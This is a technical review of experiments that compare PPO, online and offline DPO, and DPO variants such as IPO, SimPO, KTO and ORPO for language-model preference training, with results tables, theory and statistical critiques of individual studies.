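| Result | PPO ahead of both kinds of DPO on most measures | Online DPO ahead of PPO |

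The studies don't disagree about programming, or about offline DPO, which only one of them tested. In the second study, GRPO and REINFORCE with baseline (a simple algorithm that subtracts an expected reward from each actual reward) did about as well as online DPO. Both also learn from a reward model, so the study is not evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

The two studies still disagree about DPO with new responses on HH-RLHF. PPO is slightly ahead of iterative DPO in the first study but 10 points behind online DPO in the second. Win rates over the SFT model suggest that the discrepancy comes from PPO, which did much worse in the second study, while DPO did about equally well in both. In the first study, with GPT-4 as judge and ties counted as half a win, the win rate was 70.5% for iterative DPO and 72.5% for PPO. In the second, with the 7B judge, it was 69% for online DPO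 and 59% for PPO. These figures are only loosely comparable because the models and judges differ.

The three implementation settings could explain the disagreement, although they had little effect on dialogue in the first study. The smaller model, the reward model or other details of the PPO code could also be responsible, and the published results aren't enough to tell which.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) argues that DPO does better when preference data are diverse, and PPO does better when a model needs to explore beyond those data. This may help explain the results for offline DPO on code, but not the disagreement on dialogue, where both methods generated new responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF, offline DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and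 the language model cannot represent.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments have not produced a general winner. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied PPO and offline DPO to three small instruction-tuned models. An AI judge scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with a maximum of 10 points:

| Model | Before | PPO | DPO |
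|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.94 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.23 | 6.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.37 | 7.39 |

PPO leads by 0.24 points on one model, and DPO leads by 0.22 and 0.02 on the other two. Each average score comes from 80 responses. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, each average would have a standard error of about 0.22, so all three differences could easily be due to chance. The two methods also used different versions of the UltraFeedback dataset.

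Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with the same code and learning rate for every method. The main comparison used variants of GRPO instead of PPO, so it compares DPO with online reinforcement learning more broadly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best variant scored 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO was ahead by 1.5 points. On the harder MATH benchmark, five methods, including this GRPO variant, scored within 0.54 points of one another with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The ranking therefore depended on model size and the benchmark, even though the methods shared the same code.

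### An experiment for one model and one task

A developer can compare PPO and DPO for a particular model and task with three groups of runs from the same SFT model: offline DPO on the existing preference pairs, online DPO, and PPO. The online DPO and PPO runs should use the same prompts and the same reward model, trained on the existing pairs, to label new responses for online DPO and score them for PPO. Comparing PPO with offline DPO shows which gives the better model from the available labels, and comparing it with online DPO shows whether PPO still has an advantage when both methods can learn from new responses.

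PPO should use advantage normalisation and large batches from the start. The reference model should either stay frozen in all three groups or be updated in both online groups, with a frozen-reference version of each online group as a control. Each method should get the same number of trials to tune its learning rate and $\beta$. One PPO trial should repeat the best run with a different batch size, because batch size made a large difference on code.

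After the search, the developer should retrain each method at its best settings with new seeds and test the models on fresh prompts. The first study's 100 prompts were too few. With the same share of ties, a developer would need nearly 400 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a net lead of 12 wins per 100 prompts, and nearly 1,600 for a lead half as large. The judge should be a person or a model unrelated to the reward model, because a judge that shares the reward model's biases would favour whichever method exploits them best.

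The developer should also decide in advance how large a lead would justify the extra time and compute PPO needs. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO took days where DPO took hours, so the offline DPO group should include a version that uses as much compute as PPO by running a larger search. PPO is the better choice for this model and task if it beats that version by more than the chosen margin, and DPO is better if the confidence interval for PPO's lead lies entirely below that margin.

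## Separating fresh samples from the loss function

PPO and standard DPO differ both in their losses and in whether they train on fresh responses or a fixed set. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to vary one at a time:

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss | Standard DPO | Online DPO |
| Reinforcement learning loss | GRPO on a saved pool | PPO, GRPO |

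Cells in the same row differ only in the responses, and cells in the same column differ only in the loss. Most experiments fall in the top row because a preference loss can be applied to pairs from any source, whereas PPO's updates rely on recent samples from the model itself.

### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran this comparison at Google DeepMind with IPO, a relative of DPO. Its loss for one preference pair is

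$$\Big(\ell_\theta(x, y_c) - \ell_\theta(x, y_r) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the log-ratio from the derivation of DPO. The loss is smallest when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches a set value, which is 5 for β = 0.1. (The paper's main text prints this value as β/2, but its appendix implies 1/(2β).)

An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model replaced human raters, both to relabel all the training pairs and later to evaluate the results. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a separate preference model, which then compared new responses from the model being trained. Both methods therefore used the same information about what raters prefer.

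Tang and colleagues compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Suppose one method wins 40% of comparisons at a divergence of 10 and another wins 45% at 30. The second method's model may have learned more from the data, or it may only have moved further from the SFT model. Plotting every checkpoint's win rate against its divergence distinguishes these cases.

For both online and offline training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the model moved away from the SFT model. At equal divergence, online training usually did better, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summaries and helpful dialogue, but smaller for harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations. More tuning doesn't explain this lead, because the researchers varied the learning rate, β and number of steps only for offline training. However, the comparison didn't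 match compute, and online training needs more of it. The golden judge was also a larger version of the model that labelled the online responses, which may have favoured online training.

### Five possible explanations

An online run might do better because its changing model covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000, and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, since both models start from the same weights and take the same steps. The researchers then shuffled the pairs, which changed only their order. The results were hardly better than with ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Order probably matters because each pair in an online run contains responses the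 model is likely to write at that point, whereas after shuffling, many pairs come from an earlier or later stage of the run.

Offline training might do worse because its data contains worse responses. To test this, the researchers replaced both responses in every pair with responses from the final online model, which had a high win rate, and used the golden model to label the new pairs. The model trained offline on these pairs was barely better than the SFT model.

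A model trained with IPO can also classify pairs, by giving the better response the higher log-ratio. The separate preference models classified roughly 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline models peaked at about 70%. The online models classified the original pairs no better than chance but wrote better responses than the offline models. Among the offline models, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

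This result concerns the trained model's accuracy, so online training could still benefit from a more accurate labeller. The shuffled replay shows that labeller accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the replay and the online run used labels from the same preference model.

IPO and DPO are contrastive losses, which raise the probability of one response relative to another. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better response of each pair. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but on Chatbot Arena the offline version did as well or slightly better. With this SFT loss, the shuffled replay matched online training. How much the order of the data matters therefore depends on the loss, which would not have been visible in an experiment with IPO alone.

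As models grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly but did not close. The gap between online training and shuffled replay shrank much more on two of three tasks. *Aletheia* (2026) reports a similar trend for models that judge code. Online GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion, but this comparison changes both the loss and the responses.

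### Data close to the starting model

One property of offline data did make a difference. Tang and colleagues built pairs from models at different stages of online training and compared them with the original pairs:

| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | Among the best |
| SFT model and online model after 800 steps | Among the best |
| Online models after 800 and 4,000 steps | Worse |
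| Online model after 4,000 steps, for both | Worse |

At least one response in each pair had to be close to what the SFT model would write. The original pairs met this condition because the SFT model had trained on both responses. The new pairs were not clearly better than the originals, so this finding explains why some offline datasets fail but doesn't show how to match online training.

*AIR* (2025) found a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Training on pairs that combined one of the model's own responses with one from another model gave scores 2.6 points higher than training on pairs of its own responses, and 1.4 points higher than training on pairs of external responses. The quality gaps within pairs had the same distribution in each case.

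### The coverage theorem

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for an online advantage. They define coverage by how much more often a trained model could write a response than the reference model does. If the learned reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the trained model falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most a multiple of

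$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

For DPO, the maximum has to be taken over every model $\pi$ that training could produce, but for RLHF only over models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Suppose the reference model writes three responses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. The learned reward is correct for the first two and 1 point too high for the third. Its average squared error is only 0.001 because the third response is rare. But for a model that always writes the third response, the average learned reward is 1 point too high. This model writes that response 1,000 times as often as the reference model, so $C$ is 1,000.

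If a penalty keeps the KL divergence below 0.1, the model can write the third response at most 3.7% of the time, so $C$ is about 37 and the learned reward overrates the model by at most 0.04. RLHF can enforce this limit because it measures the divergence on the model's own responses, whereas DPO controls the log-ratios only for responses in its dataset.

However, the guaranteed limit is much looser. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, Song and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence is 20, while a policy that always writes the third response has a divergence of only 6.9. The bound would rule out this policy only if β exceeded 0.29.

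The theorem is compatible with the shuffled replay, where copying an online run's coverage didn't copy its success, because the two use "coverage" differently. The replay covers the responses that one online model wrote, whereas the theorem's condition for DPO involves every response an offline model might drift towards. A model trained on shuffled data can still move to responses outside the dataset, and no fresh samples would correct it. The theorem also describes the result of training under assumptions about reward error, so it can't explain why the order of the same pairs matters.

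Song and colleagues tested part of their explanation with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on fresh responses. Nobody has to label these responses. On a summarisation task with three seeds per method, the results were:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
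| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gain is about two standard errors for the smaller model and more than five for the larger one. HyPO's win rate was still below the published PPO results on the task. Fresh samples therefore seem to help by limiting drift, but that may not be their only benefit.

### When judging is easier than producing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why online training usually works better than offline training, which is puzzling for two reasons. First, a reward model trained on a set of preferences can't contain more information about raters than the preferences themselves, and neither can new responses that it labels. Second, the paper proves a version of the result that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under ideal conditions.

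The researchers reproduced the gap with Pythia models that summarise posts. They used the same DPO loss, settings and number of steps for online and offline training. For the online version, the model generated 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained on the same preferences as offline DPO. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points, whether the researchers used all the preference data or only a fraction. Choosing the best and worst of 25 probably also widened the quality gap within pairs, so the datasets differed in more than the source of their responses.

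Their explanation is that judging a summary is often easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then trains a model to score well under that rule. Offline DPO has to learn to write good summaries directly from the preferences, which is harder. Two findings support the premise that judging is easier. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO models did, and a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries was nearly as good at picking the best ones.

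If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases:

- **Two-word summaries:** Writing becomes much simpler. A round of online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- **Word overlap with a reference summary:** A judge has to know the reference text, and anyone who knows it can also write the ideal answer. Online DPO brought no improvement here, while another epoch of offline DPO helped slightly.

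Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. In the second case, the reward model doesn't have access to the reference summaries for new posts, and training on fresh responses is unlikely to help if its labels are poor.

The researchers also found that nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more pairs. When the SFT model generated all the original pairs and GPT-4o labelled them, online DPO from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO. This suggests that the pairs' closeness to the starting model explains much of the gain from a first round. But a further online round after offline DPO still improved the model.

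The shuffled replay result is harder to explain this way. The replay contained the preference model's labels for all the responses from a successful online run, so training on it should have provided much of the benefit of an easily learned rule, but with the IPO loss it mostly didn't. A simple rule may therefore help only if the model can apply it to its current responses.

In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that judging answers was reliably easier than producing them only at certain levels of exposure to the data. The advantage of online methods on summaries may therefore not carry over to factual recall.

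### Coverage that improves during training

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why the timing of samples could matter. At first, the model rarely writes the responses that would teach it most. Once training on the first batch has moved it in the right direction, it writes them more often, so the next batch is more informative. An offline learner keeps training on the starting model's responses.

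They prove this for a simplified model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on features of the response. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model covers the target, $R$ how far away the target can be, and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error. Ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of labelled pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

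With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs about a million pairs and online training about 46,000.

The theorem assumes that true preferences determine the labels for every new batch, so the online learner keeps receiving new information. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, a model trained on the original preferences labelled the new responses. The theorem therefore applies best to developers who have a good outside judge, and it doesn't solve Swamy and colleagues' puzzle.

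Kim and colleagues' experiments used an existing reward model as the judge. On summaries, five rounds of online DPO kept improving a Pythia model. Five epochs on the pairs from the first round stopped helping after one epoch and then did some harm. Llama 3 8B had similar results in general chat:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 75.9 | 52.5 |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.3 | 76.5 | 57.2 |
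| Online DPO, one round | 39.8 | 76.8 | 53.6 |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 45.4 | 77.3 | 55.5 |

Online DPO led by 4.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval but trailed by 1.6 points on TruthfulQA, so the benefit of fresh samples depends on the capability being measured.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Generating new responses at every step takes a lot of compute. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often it is necessary, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They generated responses with a copy of the model, which they updated at different intervals. In the offline runs, they never updated the copy, so all responses came from the starting model.

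| Training | Update of the generating copy | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

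A program checked the answers in mathematics, and the same reward model scored all chat responses. Updating every 100 steps was enough for the full benefit in mathematics, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. In chat, updating every ten steps produced most of the gain on AlpacaEval but less than half of it on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended responses.

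The table also shows the effects of freshness and loss separately. Switching from fixed to fresh responses with DPO raised the three scores by 5.0, 29.9 and 12.2 points. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changed them by −0.6, −7.9 and +3.9. Freshness mattered more on every test, and neither loss was better on all three. The reported errors cover uncertainty from testing but not variation between training seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

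*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested the remaining case, reinforcement learning losses on fixed responses, by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 400 steps on one saved pool with each of four losses. The best loss, GGPO, raised MATH-500 accuracy from 33.0% to 59.8% in 240 steps, so a fixed pool can support large gains. Accuracy then fell with GGPO and two of the other losses as the model moved away from the one that had generated the pool. GGPO had the highest accuracy at every checkpoint from step 160, which suggests that the choice of loss matters more when responses are old.

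### Models that learn little from their own responses

Fresh responses are not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either UltraFeedback responses or the model's own. The same preference model labelled both sets. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
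|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama, which had already been through preference training, learned more from its own responses. Zephyr first needed examples from other models, and then its own responses helped more. Phi-2's scores changed too little to conclude much. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need varied data early in preference training and high-quality data later. The best source of responses therefore depends on the starting model, and a test with only one model could favour either source.

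The task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept DPO fixed and found that a model's own responses helped mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers and made little difference on open-ended ones. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, found the largest gains in open-ended chat. The studies may disagree partly because they use "offline" differently. In *SIMPLEMIX*, offline responses came from other sources, while Lanchantin and colleagues took them from an old copy of the same model.

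### How much of PPO's lead comes from sampling

In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, switching from offline to iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap to PPO. Iterative DPO also added a reward model and an updated reference model, so if those changes also helped, fresh samples contributed less than that. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, the same switch closed only 14% of the gap, though poor tuning of DPO may be partly responsible.

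The evidence that sampling has an effect is strong, since experiments with IPO, DPO and plain SFT on the better response all found one while keeping the loss fixed. The evidence that PPO's loss adds a further advantage is weak. GRPO had no consistent lead over online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, and online DPO beat PPO in Spangher and colleagues' study. PPO's remaining lead in other studies could come from its loss, its value function, a moving reference model or better tuning.

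It is also unclear why fresh samples help when their labels add no new information about raters. Four DPO runs from the same SFT model could narrow this down:

| Run | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing dataset | Original |
| 2 | Existing dataset | Reward model trained on the original labels |
| 3 | Written once by the SFT model | Same reward model |
| 4 | Written by the current model throughout training | Same reward model |

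The difference between the first two runs is the effect of the labeller. The third run adds the effect of using the starting model's own responses, and the fourth adds the effect of keeping them fresh. All four should use the same prompts, number of pairs and reference model, and the researchers should compare the runs' scores at equal KL divergence.

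## Comparing DPO with its variants

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for DPO's loss, and usually report that theirs does better. Most of these losses use a fixed set of preferences, so an experimenter can change only the loss and keep the same model and data. But every loss has its own settings, and the same value of β has a different effect in each formula.

### What each loss changes

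For a preference pair, let $\Delta$ be DPO's margin. Let $s$ be the average log-probability per token of a response under the model being trained, and $p$ the corresponding probability:

$$\Delta = \ell_\theta(x, y_c) - \ell_\theta(x, y_r), \qquad s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad p(y) = e^{s(y)}.$$

The subscripts $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Loss | Divides by length | Reference model | Training example | SFT term |
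|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ | No | Yes | Pair | No |
| IPO | $\big(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | No | Yes | Pair | No |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_c - s_r) - \gamma\big)$ | Yes | No | Pair | No |
| KTO | $1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\theta - z_0)\big)$ if good, $1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell_\theta)\big)$ if bad | No | Yes | Single response | No |
| ORPO | $-s_c - \lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\tfrac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\tfrac{p_r}{1-p_r}\big)$ | Yes | No | Pair | Yes |

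**IPO** has a loss that is lowest at a fixed margin between the two responses, which is 5 when β = 0.1. At a margin of 7, DPO still increases the margin, while IPO reduces it toward 5.

**SimPO** drops the reference model and compares the responses' average log-probabilities per token. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a total log-probability of −120, while the rejected one has 100 tokens and a total of −80. The chosen response is less probable as a whole, but its tokens average −0.6 against −0.8, so it leads by 0.2 under SimPO. The setting γ makes the loss start to level off only once this lead reaches γ/β.

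SimPO therefore makes two changes to DPO. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests LN-DPO, which makes only one of them, dividing DPO's log-ratios by response length but keeping the reference model. In LN-DPO, the trained model's gap in length-normalised log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses has to exceed the reference model's gap, which differs from pair to pair. SimPO replaces the reference model's gap with a constant for all pairs.

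**KTO** needs only a label of good or bad for each response. The baseline $z_0$ estimates the current KL divergence from the reference model. Two weights, left out of the table, can balance good and bad examples. The table gives the form from the original 2024 paper, but *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists KTO with a logarithm around the sigmoid, so two experiments on "KTO" may use different losses. The difference matters for badly misjudged responses. If a good response has $\beta(\ell_\theta - z_0) = -4$, the original loss gives it a gradient weight of 0.018 and the logarithmic one gives it 0.98.

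**ORPO** adds an SFT term on the chosen response, so it can train a base model without a separate SFT stage. It compares odds instead of probabilities, so an average token probability of 0.6 becomes odds of 1.5.

### Eight losses in one setup

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, put eight losses through the same pipeline. They began with ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training:

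| Starting model | Loss | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | ORPO with its SFT term | 14.8 |
| SFT model | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 |
| SFT model | ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4 |

Moving SFT out of ORPO's loss and into its own stage raised the score from 14.8 to 24.1, level with DPO. Adding the stage alone didn't help, since an SFT model trained with the full ORPO loss (second row) scored slightly lower than the base model trained the same way. The researchers didn't report a base model trained without the SFT term, which would complete the two-by-two design. The best learning rates also differed, from $10^{-5}$ in the first row to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in the third, so the effect of removing the term isn't fully separate from that of the learning rate.

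For the main comparison, they gave ORPO's comparison term its own β and tuned every method, usually trying at least six values of β and several learning rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO, so a shared β of 0.1 would have been 33 times too high for DPO and ten times too low for SimPO.

The table shows results for each method at its best settings. The Llama columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the Qwen column gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Pairwise losses depend on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, while pointwise losses push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately.

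| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, without SFT term | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

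On the 8B model, the pairwise losses score 5.1 points higher on average than the pointwise losses, and the worst pairwise loss beats the best pointwise one. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so if the type of loss makes no difference, the probability of this split is 1/70 (p = 0.014). The researchers drew this conclusion from the Llama models in the first version of their paper. They added Mistral 7B and the Qwen models later, so the same split on Mistral is a better test than the original p-value. On the 3B model, the difference is only 0.5 points.

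The order within the pairwise group is much less certain. ORPO scores highest on the 8B model, but it ranks last of the four when each method's score is the average of its three best configurations.

The eight losses differ in more than whether they compare responses in pairs or score them singly, so the best evidence comes from runs that kept the score formula fixed and changed only how the loss used it. ORPO's comparison term and ASFT use the same odds formula, and on the 8B model the pairwise version scored 7.4 points higher. With two other formulas on Qwen2.5 14B, the pairwise versions scored 2.4 and 0.9 points higher. The study didn't include KTO, which also scores responses singly.

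### Why comparing two responses may help

Some prompts receive higher scores than others regardless of the model's response. This does not affect a pairwise loss, because adding the same constant to both responses' scores leaves their difference unchanged, but it does affect a pointwise loss.

Suppose the chosen response to a prompt has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, so the model already ranks them correctly. A pairwise loss like DPO's raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one with gradients of equal size, $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. The pointwise ASFT loss raises the chosen score with a gradient of size $1 - \sigma(3) = 0.05$ and lowers the rejected score with one of size $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Most of the update therefore goes into lowering the general level of scores for this prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this takes up capacity the model could have used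 for pairs it still gets wrong.

The researchers tested the idea with tiny neural networks on artificial data, averaging over 1,000 seeds. All losses did equally well when no prompt had a built-in advantage. When some prompts had one, the pairwise losses did better in medium-sized networks, but the gap closed in larger ones. This fits the results for language models, where the types of loss differed little on easy summaries and for the small 3B model in general chat. However, the researchers inferred which tasks had "intermediate difficulty" partly from where the gap appeared. A stronger test would measure difficulty first and then predict the gap.

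In the first version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave a reason why many losses behave alike. As β approaches zero, DPO weights every pair equally, because $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ approaches one half whatever the margin Δ is. They proved that the gradients of IPO, SimPO and three other losses then point in the same direction as DPO's. The proof treats response length the same way in every loss, so it doesn't cover how length normalisation makes SimPO differ from DPO.

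### How much SFT data the variants need

To measure the effect of the SFT stage, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of UltraChat (207,865 conversations) and then applied each preference loss. With 10% of the data, all methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2. Increasing the data from 3% to 5% more than doubled the score. Below 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the losses without a reference model.

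Like earlier tests of small SFT datasets, this one mostly measures chat style, so the result may not hold for mathematics or coding. The researchers also reused the settings they had tuned on the full-data SFT model, which may have put the smaller sets at a disadvantage.

### Twenty losses on school mathematics

Li compared more losses on a narrower task. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each, on solutions the model had generated for GSM8K's training problems. DPO averaged 49.8% on the test. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, and SimPO the lowest, 38.2%. After correction for 19 comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO.

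A separate comparison of fewer methods covered several model sizes. These are the GSM8K scores, with two ways of extracting the answer for the largest model:

| Method | 1.5B, strict parser | 7B, strict parser | 7B, flexible parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

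Under the strict parser, SimPO goes from worst to best. At 1.5 billion parameters, it trailed the best GRPO variant by 19.3 points, while the spread on MATH was 0.54 points. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about 1 point, far less than changing the model's size, and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

### What the experiments can detect

Li states that five seeds are enough to detect a difference of 1 point with 80% power, but these scores vary too much for that to be right. DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points, and the corrected significance threshold is 0.05/19, or 0.0026. If both methods vary this much, a difference has to exceed about 6.3 points to be significant, and the true difference has to be about 8 points for 80% power. The experiment would detect a true gain of 1 point less than 1% of the time.

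Some variants could therefore be usefully better than DPO even though none was significantly better. Before correction for multiple comparisons, the 95% interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points. ORPO was one of the best of 19 variants, so its measured lead is probably too high, but the data provide no evidence that the true lead is zero. Part of any real lead could come from ORPO's SFT term, since plain SFT also beat DPO at this size.

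The training code didn't pass the seed to the component that orders the data, so many runs that should have differed were identical. In the experiment with 20 losses, 12 methods ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs. Yet the published standard deviations of the test scores are at least 0.6 points for every method. The tests always took the model's most likely token, so identical models should get identical scores, and it is unclear what those standard deviations measure.

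Li found and reported the error, then retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three working seeds each. The resulting scores, shown as 1.5B in the table above, are better evidence than the 100 runs. They also weaken the claim about 1 point, because IPO led DPO by 3.2 points. IPO's three runs scored between 52.0 and 52.5, and DPO's between 48.2 and 49.6. Both used β = 0.1 without tuning, so the lead may come from the settings rather than the loss. Nobody repeated the 7-billion-parameter runs with working seeds, so there is only one independent run per method at that size.

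### Strict parsing and SimPO's rise

The flexible parser takes the last number in the response. With this parser, SimPO falls from first place to fourth at 7 billion parameters, 4 points behind DPO.

The flexible score can also be wrong, though. SimPO scored 4.9 points lower with it, which can happen if a model gives the right answer and then writes another number. An answer that either parser accepts is probably right, so the higher of a model's two scores is a reasonable lower limit on its accuracy. That gives 85.8 for SimPO and 85.0 for DPO, a gap too small to separate them with 1,319 questions and one run each. SimPO caught up with DPO between the two sizes, but there is no good evidence that it overtook DPO.

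The parser matters even more for the 3-billion-parameter model. SFT raised its score from 10.7 to 18.0 with the strict parser but lowered it from 62.9 to 44.3 with the flexible one.

The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the runs on smaller models in the main comparison trained all the weights. Li checked whether this mattered by training the 3B model both ways, and the strict scores differed by less than 2 points. But formatting kept almost all strict scores at that size low, so the check could easily have missed a difference in mathematics.

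### SimPO with an unusual β

Li describes the settings of the 20 losses as the published defaults, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which are not the values SimPO's developers recommend. The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) lists 2.0 or 2.5 for β and 0.3 to 1.6 for γ. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses β = 2.0 and γ = 1.0, citing a recommended γ/β ratio of about 0.5. Li's β is at least 20 times lower than the values in either paper, and Li's γ/β ratio is 5.

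A ratio of 5 means that SimPO's loss starts to level off only when the chosen response's tokens are, on average, $e^5$ or about 148 times as probable as those of the rejected one. Few realistic pairs could get there. The low β also makes the loss treat good and bad rankings almost alike:

| Settings | Weight if the chosen response leads by 1 per token | Weight if it trails by 1 per token |
|---|---|---|
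| β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

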